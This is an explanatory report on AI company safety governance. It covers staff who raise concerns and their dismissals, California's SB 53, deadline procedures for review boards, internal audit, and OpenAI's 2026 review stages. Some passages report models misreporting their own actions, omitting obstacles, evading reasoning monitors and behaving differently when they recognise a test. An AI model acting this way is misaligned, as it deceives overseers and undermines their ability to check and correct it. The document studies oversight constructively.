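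Selection bias is a bigger problem for anyone estimating how dangerous deferral usually is. Investigators write hundreds of pages about a postponement that ended in disaster, but hardly anybody writes about a harmless one. Suppose organisations postpone 1,000 safety questions and 10 of those delays cause serious harm. Suppose also that all 10 become public, along with 2% of the harmless ones, or about 20. Readers would then know of about 30 cases, a third of which ended badly, although the true rate was 1%.

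The AI cases are just as unrepresentative, but for a different reason. They became public because Google and ChatGPT are famous, because somebody leaked documents or because OpenAI chose to publish. Smaller companies may postpone the same questions without any reporter noticing. Delays that prevented harm are especially hard to identify, because nobody can count the teenagers who would have become attached to a chatbot feature if it had launched.

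A company can get a fairer sample from its own records. An auditor picks a past date, such as two years ago, lists every safety question that was open on that day, and follows each one forward. The list has to be complete before anyone looks up what happened, or people will remember the questions that caused trouble and forget the rest. With 40 questions, the auditor could report how many the board answered, how long the answers took, how many products stayed on sale in the meantime, and how many caused harm that an earlier answer could have prevented. Finding no such harm would be weak evidence that delay is safe, because even if 1% of open questions led to serious harm, a sample of 40 would contain no cases about two times in three.

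## What happens to staff who object

When a review board leaves a question open, how the company treats the person who raised it affects whether anyone raises the next one. An overruled reviewer can drop the matter or try *escalation*, which means taking the concern to someone with more authority, inside or outside the company.

| Route | What the reviewer may gain | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|
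| Manager | A quick fix without a formal dispute | The manager may be the person who overruled them, and also writes their appraisal |
| Review board | A recorded answer from people with a say in the launch | Days of preparation and the product team's goodwill |
| Directors | A hearing from people who can overrule the chief executive | The trust of every manager they bypass |
| Regulator | An investigator who can demand documents | A long wait, perhaps a lawyer's fees, and suspicion at work |
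| Outside safety organisation | An expert second opinion | The job, if the company decides that they shared secrets |
| Press | Fast public pressure | Usually the job, if the company finds out |

Reviewers normally start with their manager because it is the least risky route, but going up one level at a time is slow. A concern takes seven weeks to reach the directors if the manager replies after a week, the review board meets two weeks later, and the directors meet four weeks after that. OpenAI ran its preparedness tests on GPT-4o in one week, so on that schedule a reviewer who found a problem during the tests would have reached the directors long after the launch.

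### Why the risk falls on individuals

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, by Sanna Ali and three colleagues, describes what it is like to raise these concerns. The team contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, mostly current or former ethics workers at technology companies. Four of the 25 refused to be recorded. Many of those contacted declined an interview because they had signed non-disclosure agreements or company lawyers had advised them about intellectual property. The study therefore probably misses some of the people with the most to lose by speaking.

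The interviewees said product managers held much of the power, because they controlled the schedule and brought together the people and money a product needed. An ethics worker who wanted to test a model for bias, or replace a faulty dataset, often had to ask a product manager to pay for it. Most product teams were friendly and agreed with the aim, but they resisted when the advice was likely to delay a launch. One former ethics worker said no vice president would support a team "getting in the way of somebody's product launch". Interviewees had better experiences when a team consulted them at the design stage, but many teams did so only after training the model.

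Ethics workers in the study had little formal authority, so they relied on persuasion. One worker rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and told product teams she was there to help them make a better product. Persuasion depends on personal relationships, which reorganisations break up. One intern had three bosses in three months.

Staff who object take a career risk, because companies tend to judge them on launches and business targets. One interviewee, whom the study calls Dave, had started the AI ethics work at his previous company. He left because he expected to be the one to find a serious problem around a launch and have to blow the whistle, and he realised he had no protection. Many participants thought people from marginalised groups faced more of this pressure. People from these groups were also more likely to feel they had to speak up, since some had experienced discrimination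 themselves.

The study includes one sceptic, a director at a large company who said he had never needed its fairness team. He said that small teams couldn't audit every product and that each product team had its own standards and launch reviews. Researchers would need to interview many more people like him to learn whether managers see delays for ethics work differently from other delays.

Later research supports much of this. The ethics staff in *Minimum Viable Ethics* also depended on persuasion and had trouble changing launches. The review of 161 studies also reports that ethics work had low priority and staff were overworked, based mostly on interviews like these.

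None of this research measures how often companies punish people who object. A company could find out by comparing the promotions and departures of staff who filed formal objections with those of colleagues in similar jobs who didn't.

### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell at Google

Gebru and Mitchell jointly led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 Gebru co-wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, including their energy use and the biases they pick up from internet text. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its employees. She replied that she would do so only if Google met certain conditions, such as telling her who had objected and why, and that otherwise she would work out a date to leave. In early December she announced that Google had fired her.

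Google said Gebru had resigned, which she denied. Jeff Dean, who ran its AI research, wrote that the company couldn't meet her conditions and had accepted her decision to leave. He said that the paper ignored relevant research and was submitted a day before its deadline, although internal review needed two weeks. Some of Gebru's colleagues said Google often approved papers at short notice. Google also objected to an email to colleagues in which she had criticised its diversity efforts. Chief executive Sundar Pichai later apologised that her departure had made some staff doubt their place at Google, but he did not say that the company had been wrong about the paper.

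Google fired Mitchell in February 2021. She had reportedly used a script to search her messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by taking confidential documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell linked her dismissal to her criticism of discrimination and of Google's treatment of Gebru. Both accounts could be accurate, because someone may break a security rule while collecting evidence of mistreatment.

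A conference published the paper in March 2021, so anyone can judge its quality. To judge the dispute, we would also need to know how Google handled other papers that arrived a day before their deadlines. If it usually approved them, lateness is a poor explanation for how it treated this one. The dispute was about publishing research, so it is weak evidence about who could delay a product at Google. But it showed other ethics workers what could happen to them if they voiced criticism, and many of the people Ali and her colleagues interviewed mentioned Gebru.

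### OpenAI's exit terms

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. People who refused risked losing their *vested equity*, the stake in the company they had already earned, which was often worth more than everything else they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who later spoke about Microsoft's test in India, refused to sign. He said he had given up his equity so that he could criticise OpenAI in future, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

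Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed by the clause and hadn't known about it. The company dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

A threat like this can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out. For someone with $1 million in vested equity, a 5% chance of losing it is an expected cost of $50,000 for one critical interview. Few people would take that risk to tell a reporter that a safety test had been rushed. Outsiders therefore can't take the silence of people who left OpenAI before May 2024 as a sign that they were satisfied. An auditor at any company should read the current exit agreement and ask whether the company has released people who signed older versions.

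### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper on monitoring a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, which people can read to catch a model that is planning something it shouldn't. All three said they had warned OpenAI about new designs that would make models more capable but harder to monitor. Korbak was also OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

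On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused", and within weeks the company was investigating a leak. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes what followed. According to Balesni, investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher working on METR's inquiry, as the suspected leaker. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Greenblatt. A week later OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings. They and Greenblatt deny leaking.

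The researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons and put none of the details in writing. The table draws on their accounts in Hindustan Times and The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

| Researcher | Reason given, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
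| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organisations | OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and he removed company secrets first |
| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

OpenAI said that the three had violated clear rules on sensitive information and that it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", referring to the open letter the researchers had just published. It also said, "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns," according to Financial Express. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company hadn't approved Signal but that using it wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She also said OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself.

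OpenAI didn't say what the further breach was, because it generally keeps employment matters private. That is a fair reason, since a detailed public accusation could lead to a lawsuit or reveal the secrets the company was trying to protect. But without those details, outsiders can't check the most important part of its case.

The researchers addressed their letter to board members, the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, keep its models monitorable and let its researchers talk openly with the rest of the field. They also wanted clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety groups. According to *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, a research leader told staff that OpenAI "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations. The researchers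 feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop outside auditors, but it signed agreements with four organisations in November. The agreements are good news for outside review but don't explain why OpenAI fired the researchers.

Mowshowitz cites an earlier case as a reason for scepticism. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, reportedly over an alleged leak, but he says it was really for taking security concerns to the board. A second disputed dismissal makes retaliation somewhat more plausible, but doesn't prove it in either case.

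To judge whether OpenAI retaliated, it would most help to know whether it had a written rule against the researchers' conduct at the time, and how it treated other people who did the same things. The researchers say in their letter that the company was working out its policies for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along. Its security team questioned other employees too, so the company could compare the outcomes. If colleagues who had never criticised OpenAI used Signal with outsiders and kept their jobs, then using Signal was probably not the real reason it fired the researchers. Retaliation is less likely if it also fired uncritical colleagues for the same conduct.

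*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 20 House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked him to tell them by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns.

### What California's law protects

SB 53, California's frontier AI law, took effect in January 2026. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a colleague in a similar job who can investigate or fix the problem. The developer also may not use a contract to stop such reports.

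To be protected, the employee needs reasonable grounds to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send the person who reported a monthly update, and normally show these reports to officers and directors every quarter. In court, the employee must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons without the report.

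These protections have large gaps:

- They don't cover contractors, or product engineers who come across a danger outside their own job.
- A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so an ethics worker in Dave's position might still have no protection under this law.
- They don't cover disclosures to journalists or private safety organisations.

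An older California law partly fills the first two gaps. It protects employees in any job who report suspected lawbreaking to the government or inside the company, but a dangerous system may not break any law.

The third gap is central to the OpenAI dispute. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, said that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside AI safety organisations and that there probably shouldn't be one. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, quotes him and concludes that the three would probably not qualify as protected whistleblowers on the known facts. Bullock's view is reasonable, since such a law could let an employee hand trade secrets to any private group that claimed to work on safety. But outside specialists may understand a technical danger better than a government office does, and OpenAI had itself invited METR in.

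Korbak could make a different argument, because SB 53 can protect a warning to a manager and he believes OpenAI fired him for warning colleagues that it was losing the ability to monitor its models. He would have to show that he had reported a specific, catastrophic danger, and a general argument against one kind of model design might not be enough. If he succeeded, OpenAI could no longer refuse to explain why it fired him, and would have to prove in court that it would have done so anyway.

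Going to a regulator also has practical limits. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office, according to the Associated Press. When investigators struggle to get documents, an employee who can name a particular test report and its date helps them much more than one who says the company is reckless.

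### David Robinson's resignation

Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, helped draft its *Preparedness Framework* and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches, according to NDTV Profit. In early October 2026, he explained his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

Robinson mainly criticises *iterative deployment*, OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, watching for problems and then strengthening the safeguards. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, he argues that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" because problems have to appear before anyone fixes them. The failures do more damage as models grow more capable. Better testing may not solve this, because a model that recognises a test can behave well during the test and differently afterwards.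 He concludes that the time for trial and error is over.

Robinson wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with slow, careful planning and several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. Mint quotes his two proposals, that companies should draw on the safety expertise of other fields, and that before building significantly more capable systems they need new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching.

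Layers of protection help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of two safeguards fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both fail together only once in 10,000. But if every failure comes from the same faulty network setting, which disables both, they fail together once in 100 and the second safeguard adds nothing. An AI company copying a nuclear plant's layers of protection would need to look for shared causes of failure as well as add monitors.

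OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It had done both that year. The summer pause followed a break-in at another company, which fits Robinson's description of learning from failure. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence for OpenAI's position, because the company acted on test results before release.

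People who favour iterative deployment can point out that some problems appear only when real people use a product, and that aviation learned a lot from crashes. Whether the approach makes sense depends largely on how bad the next failure could be. Releasing a chatbot and correcting it a week later may be reasonable if the likely harm is bad advice that people can recover from. The approach is poor for a model that could copy itself beyond the company's control, because the company might not get a chance to correct it.

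### Weighing a resignation as evidence

Others had left this way before Robinson. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could wipe out humanity. Outsiders can learn more about a company's review from some of these statements than from others.

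Silence is hard to interpret because the people who speak out are a small and unusual sample. Suppose ten people leave each of two companies over safety. The first company threatens to take away their equity if they criticize it, and one speaks out. The second lets them talk freely, and six do. Newspaper readers would think the second company was much worse, although the same number left each for the same reason. People also stay quiet because they need a reference or a visa, or still have friends at the company. Others stay in their jobs because they think they can do more good inside.

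The weight of an objector's account also depends on what that person could see. Robinson was well placed to judge how carefully OpenAI prepared its launches, but he wouldn't have learned from his job alone what the directors discussed in private. Leike knew how much computing power his team received. Coxon worked at Anthropic, and Hindustan Times reports that METR's published findings on OpenAI's agents alarmed him shortly before he resigned. His alarm shows how one informed reader took those findings, but it doesn't independently confirm what OpenAI did.

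Staff who leave have interests. They may be starting a rival organisation or promoting a policy, or they may be angry with a former boss. Companies have interests too, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public when it answered Robinson and the three researchers.

Claims are most useful when somebody else can check them. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", without saying exactly why. He may be right, but a regulator can't do much with such a general warning. Leike, by contrast, said his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune later reported that the team never received the share OpenAI had promised it, which company records could confirm or disprove.

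Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time, according to the House Democrats' letter, which cites the New York Times. OpenAI later acknowledged that its monitoring hadn't covered all the training runs in which models used tools. This admission strongly supports the employees' technical point, but it doesn't confirm what the executives said. An investigator would need the original messages to confirm that. California's complaint makes similar charges about monitoring, but it quotes current and former employees on the wider danger, so its evidence may partly overlap with the two employees' accounts.

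An auditor inside the company can get a more representative picture by interviewing everyone who left the oversight team in the past two years, including people who said nothing in public. The company would first have to release them in writing from any confidentiality obligation that would stop them from speaking to the auditor. The auditor should ask for details such as what each person requested, who refused and on what date, and check them against emails and minutes.

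## Rules that make a board decide

A board that keeps putting questions off can adopt a procedure that forces an answer. It should do this before the next hard question arrives, because members will agree on deadlines more easily when they don't yet know whose product will be held up.

1. Write the question so that the board can answer yes or no. "Is the chatbot safe for teenagers?" invites a discussion, while "May 16-year-olds sign up?" needs a vote. Write down at the same time what evidence would lead to each answer.
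2. Name one owner, who has the staff and money to produce that evidence. This will often be the product manager, with reviewers checking the work.
3. Set the default to "wait", so that the people who want the product have a reason to get the question answered.
4. Fix an expiry date on which the board must vote. If the vote is tied or doesn't happen, the answer is no, and the owner can come back with new evidence. Reviewers need a deadline too, or they could block a product by never finishing their checks.
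5. Allow one extension, with a maximum length. Whoever asks for it has to say what the board will know on the new date that it doesn't know now.
6. Record dissent under the members' names, with a prediction that later events could prove right or wrong.
7. Check the conditions after launch. Each one needs a date and a measure, and the approval should lapse on that date unless the board renews it.

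Suppose the company with the companion chatbot wants it to remember what users said in earlier conversations. The safety team worries that the chatbot will remind a teenager of a past crisis at a bad moment. The board's log could look like this:

| Date | Entry |
|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | Question: may the chatbot remember conversations with users aged 16 and 17 from one session to the next? Owner: Helen Marsh, product manager. Default: memory stays off for these users. Evidence needed for a yes: the chatbot brings up a past crisis unprompted in at most 10 of 1,000 test conversations. Vote: 22 February. |
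| 15 February | First test: 31 of 1,000. Marsh asks for four weeks to build a filter and test it. |
| 22 February | The board grants the only extension, to 22 March. Memory stays off. |
| 15 March | Second test, with new conversations: 6 of 1,000. |
| 22 March | Yes, by five votes to two. Condition: Marsh reports complaints about unwanted reminders on 21 June. The approval ends that day unless the board renews it, and the limit for renewal is one complaint a month per 10,000 teenage users. Dissent: Ortiz and Brandt think the test conversations were too tame and expect complaints to exceed the limit. |
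| 5 April | Launch. |
| 21 June | Complaints in May: 3 per 10,000. The board does not renew the approval, and Marsh turns memory off for 16- and 17-year-olds the same day. |

In June the safety team didn't have to persuade anyone to withdraw a popular feature, because its approval was ending anyway. The two dissenters also turned out to be right, and the board should remember that the next time those two call a test too mild. A drawback of the procedure was that teenagers who would have liked the feature waited 12 weeks for it.

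### Aviation's repair deadlines

A "wait" default is harder to apply to a product that people already use, because waiting means switching something off. Airlines face a similar problem every day when a part fails on an aircraft with passengers booked.

Airlines use a *minimum equipment list*, which sets out which equipment may be broken when an aircraft takes off, and for how long. The regulator publishes a master list for each type of aircraft. Each airline writes its own version, which may be stricter but not looser, and the regulator approves it. Any part that affects whether the aircraft is fit to fly and isn't on the list has to work before the aircraft leaves. An entry can also require precautions, such as disconnecting the faulty part or avoiding certain weather.

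US Federal Aviation Administration rules allow 3, 10 or 120 days for repairs in the main categories. A further category covers items whose entries state their own limits. The count starts the day after the crew or mechanics record the fault, so an airline that records a three-day fault on Monday has until the end of Thursday to fix it. An airline may have standing permission to extend the 3-day and 10-day limits once, provided it tells the regulator within 24 hours. When the time runs out, the aircraft is grounded automatically, without a meeting.

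A review board could copy several features of this system. People who aren't trying to dispatch a particular flight write the list in advance, the deadline depends on the kind of fault, and the permission to fly includes temporary precautions. Under a similar rule, the company could have kept its chatbot open to 16-year-olds for 30 days while it added a link to a crisis line. Access for under-18s would then have ended unless the board had voted to keep it.

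Other features don't transfer as well to AI companies. An airline knows how a broken pump affects a plane and how to replace it, but there may be no known way to make a chatbot safe for lonely teenagers, and a 10-day deadline won't change that. Regulators let a plane fly with a fault because the remaining equipment keeps the flight acceptably safe. An AI company often can't show that its remaining safeguards are enough, because it doesn't know how they depend on each other. It also can't withdraw a model from use once outsiders have downloaded it.

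Aviation has had trouble with hidden connections between faults too. Before a Spanair flight left Madrid on 20 August 2008, a heater was overheating the plane's temperature probe on the ground. Mechanics disconnected the heater, as the airline's list of deferrable faults allowed. The crew then tried to take off without extending the flaps, the warning that should have alerted them didn't sound, and 154 people died. The heater and the warning system shared an electrical relay, though Spanish investigators could not establish for certain why the warning had failed. A board that defers a fault should therefore ask what else might have the same cause. The testers who thought OpenAI's GPT-4o update felt slightly off had also noticed a symptom without knowing its cause.

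Airlines around the world use these lists and flying is very safe, but this is weak evidence that the deadlines make flying safer. Airlines also have licensed mechanics, independent accident investigators and regulators who can take away their right to fly.

### Protecting the people who run the procedure

A reviewer whose budget depends on a product manager will find it hard to insist on an expiry date. The separate safety department described earlier solves part of this problem if it reports directly to a senior executive and has access to the directors. Fixing the department's budget for the year also helps, because an executive who dislikes an answer then can't cut the budget during that year.

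The company can also limit the number of major launches to what its review staff can handle. Suppose 12 reviewers each have 400 hours for reviews in a quarter, or 4,800 hours in total. If the company reserves a fifth for emergencies, 3,840 hours remain, enough for six major launches at 600 hours each. A product team that wants a seventh has to pay for more reviewers or wait until the next quarter. The company needs to set the 600-hour figure in advance, like the difficulty weights for launches.

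The board also needs rules about itself. *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out five choices: what the board is responsible for, its legal structure, who sits on it, how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company, and what resources it has. Each choice affects whether the board answers the questions it is given. For example, a board can easily refuse a launch if approval requires a unanimous vote, but it will almost never stop one if unanimity is required to do so. A board of outside experts may be more independent, but without staff it will depend on the product team for evidence.

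Somebody also has to check that the company follows its own procedure. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, recommends the *three lines* model, which many large companies use. In an AI company, the first line would be the product and research teams, who manage the risks of what they build. The second line, risk and safety staff, advises and challenges them. The third line, internal audit, examines whether the company's risk management works and reports to the directors, so the directors don't have to rely on managers' accounts of their own work.

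An internal auditor would check the settings on a sample of accounts to see whether memory really stayed off until April, but wouldn't decide whether the chatbot should remember teenagers' conversations. The auditor could also search emails for safety questions that never reached the log, which would be even more useful. Schuett also suggests that internal audit could be a contact point for whistleblowers, which would have given staff like those in the previous section someone to tell besides their own managers.

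Schuett also acknowledges that audits slow people down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognise a bad practice. An auditor trained in accounting may confirm that a safety test took place without noticing that it measured the wrong thing.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) covers practical choices, such as how much technical information auditors see, whether they come from inside or outside the company, and how often they audit. An outside firm may be more independent, but each outsider with access could leak a model's secrets. An annual audit could easily come several models late, since OpenAI released one flagship model in September 2026, shelved another that month and had released a third by November. Checking the decision log every quarter and auditing the whole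 system once a year would be a reasonable compromise. The paper presents audit practices from other industries as a basis for exploring solutions, and there is little public evidence yet of how they work in a frontier AI company.

### OpenAI's reviews from training to release

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines resemble parts of this procedure. They ask for a safety case before a company starts or continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested safety cases for decisions about development and deployment, and other industries have used them for much longer. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) specifies that each case covers deployment "in a given context", so a case for running a model in a sealed test environment does not cover running it with internet access.

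Under the September guidelines, a safety case has to cover how training discourages bad behaviour and how the company contains and monitors the model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* gives some details. Developers should track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds for blocking the run. They should also attack their own test environments using versions of the model in training, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do.

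*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, describes how a finished safety case is reviewed. Someone else on the team looks for flaws in the argument, independently assesses the risk and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. The leaders in charge of a run are accountable, including in their performance reviews, for its safety case and for the response to any incident. If a priority alert goes unacknowledged past its time limit, the run pauses automatically. If somebody finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company starts a plan to pause every affected run.

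This procedure is stronger than the advisory role OpenAI gave its Safety Advisory Group in 2025. A head of safety with a veto can stop a run without first persuading the chief executive, and a written dissent is hard to edit out later. But all the named veto holders are senior managers, and the research head probably wants the run to go ahead. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that the power to stop work isn't concentrated at one level of management. He calls the full list far ahead of current practice, but doubts that completing it would make a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

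In November, OpenAI wrote that a model needs a safety review to advance from research to internal use and then to release. The table lists what the company expects at each point, based on the two 2026 posts and its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

| Before | What OpenAI expects | What it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Starting or continuing a frontier training run | A safety case, a dissent report with a reply, and no veto from the senior reviewers | How close the documents must come to a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an aspiration |
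| Internal use | A review that finds the combined protections sufficient for the model's abilities and access | What counts as sufficient, and whether the Safety Advisory Group reviews the decision |
| Release | A further review, and a written justification for accepting the remaining risk | Whether the model has crossed a risk threshold, which rests partly on "holistic judgment" |

The clearest rules apply to training, the stage furthest from the public. The Indian Express notes that the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so the individual vetoes don't extend to internal use or release. A model that employees use can reach the company's code, internal messages and much of the internet, so a mistake in internal use could do more damage than one inside a sealed test environment. The training rules are also partly a plan, since according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*,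 OpenAI worded them as things companies should do, had begun to put them into practice, and expected to adjust them.

Some of OpenAI's other rules do have dates. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the safety report on its most capable models. It doesn't consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. This saves work when the new model arrives on time, but GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a planned release may not happen. A stricter rule would end this exemption on the day OpenAI cancels the new model.

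OpenAI has also set deadlines for disclosing incidents in which its models misbehave, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, which cites Axios. Any employee can flag an incident. The deadline is six business days for cases that are ready to publish and 12 for cases that need a minor investigation. More complex cases can take longer, with no stated limit. OpenAI could set a date for each complex case when it opens one, just as an airline's list gives even its unusual items their own limit. An auditor should check how many incidents are classed as complex.

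GPT-6.2 Astra, released later in the autumn, gives some idea of what the new reviews allow. OpenAI had shelved its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because that model misreported its own actions. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the system card, where OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, and it may have had good reasons to treat these faults as less serious than those of GPT-6.1 Astra. A director could find out by asking which results would have blocked the release and whether anyone wrote them down before the tests.

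### Gaming, rewriting, blocked products and haste

Product teams can game fixed triggers. Suppose the chatbot's true rate of unwanted reminders is 15 in 1,000 conversations, above the limit of 10. The chatbot will still pass a single test of 1,000 conversations about 12% of the time by luck. If the team can run the test five times and report the best result, the chance of passing rises to about 47%. The board can prevent this by logging every test, including failures, and having reviewers choose new conversations each time.

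An advanced model may behave differently during a test than in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that a test environment that looked realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. One of OpenAI's studies found, to the company's surprise, that models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. So a fixed test can help a board compare two models, but a score of 95% doesn't mean the model will behave well 95% of the time after launch. The board needs the post-launch check to find out how often it does.

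Companies also rewrite rules that get in their way, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. A board can't stop directors from changing a policy, and sometimes they should change it, because an old rule may be wrong. But the board can ask for a rule that changes never apply to a product already under review, so that nobody can change a policy to get that product approved. Publishing changes helps less when a company can do it after a launch. OpenAI promises to publish material changes to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, and the reasons for them, within 30 days, so it could change a rule, launch a model two days later and explain the change afterward.

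The objection about useful products is more serious. A "wait" default could hold back a feature that reads text aloud to blind users because one reviewer has a minor question about its accent. The board can deal with this as airlines do, by using "wait" only for questions about serious harm and letting products that raise minor ones go ahead with a repair deadline. A small trial may also answer the question while most users wait. Starting risk management earlier helps too. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends doing it before the final training run to make it less of a burden.

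OpenAI's experience in August 2026 gives a rough idea of how much a "wait" default disrupts work. After the Hugging Face attack, the company stopped models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It then opened a more limited and secure route and assessed workloads one at a time before letting them resume. This work caused significant costs and delays. The stop also affected safety research, which OpenAI moved to the front of the queue for secure environments. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, but still released Astra in early September. This was one company under unusual pressure, so its experience shows that a "wait" default can be workable,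 but not how much disruption it would cause in an ordinary year.

A deadline may rush the board into approving something, and this is the hardest objection to answer. In the procedure above, a missed deadline means no, so unsure members can let it pass, but evidence from medicine suggests that this may not be enough. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), studied the American drug regulator after it accepted deadlines for its reviews. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to have safety problems later, including withdrawal from the market. The pattern appeared even though the regulator could have met its deadlines by refusing the drugs, and missing a deadline didn't approve anything. Staff at the regulator disputed the data, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

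A company can reduce the pressure by not judging its board on how many products the board approves on time. It can also compare decisions made in the last week before a deadline with earlier ones, and see which approvals it later had to withdraw. Some hurried mistakes will still get through, but the check after launch gives the board a second chance to catch them if the company can still switch the product off.

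## Checks from outside the company

The procedures described so far rely on people the company employs. Outside assessors don't depend on the company for promotion, but it may still pay them, choose what they see, edit their report and launch the product regardless. Anyone relying on an outside check should find out who pays the assessors, what they may see, whether they can publish, and whether the company has to stop anything when they object.

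### Tests shortly before release

For years the usual outside check was a test of a nearly finished model. OpenAI described its terms for this work in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). It offers all its assessors payment, as money or free use of its models, though some decline it. OpenAI says the payment never depends on the results. It reviews and approves what assessors publish, to protect confidential information and check the facts. In the contract excerpts OpenAI released, confidential information includes the contract's terms, so an assessor bound by them would need permission to tell readers how much control OpenAI had.

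METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under similar conditions in June 2026, with access to the final version, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought. METR (2026) began its account by warning that it had signed a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's "comms and legal team required review and approval of this post". Because of this warning, readers know that OpenAI may have influenced the post, though they can't tell whether it did.

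Outside assessors sometimes change what a company does. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, it asked outsiders to review its method for estimating the worst a criminal could do by retraining the model. OpenAI changed the method in response, recorded which recommendations it adopted and explained why it rejected the others. An auditor can ask for a record like this after any outside assessment.

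But OpenAI doesn't have to wait for an assessor to be satisfied. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body with deep technical expertise, could not verify that the final version of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards worked. OpenAI said it had fixed the issue and that its own outside testers had confirmed the safeguards blocked every serious attack the testers had verified. OpenAI may well have been right, but the public had to rely on the company's own account.

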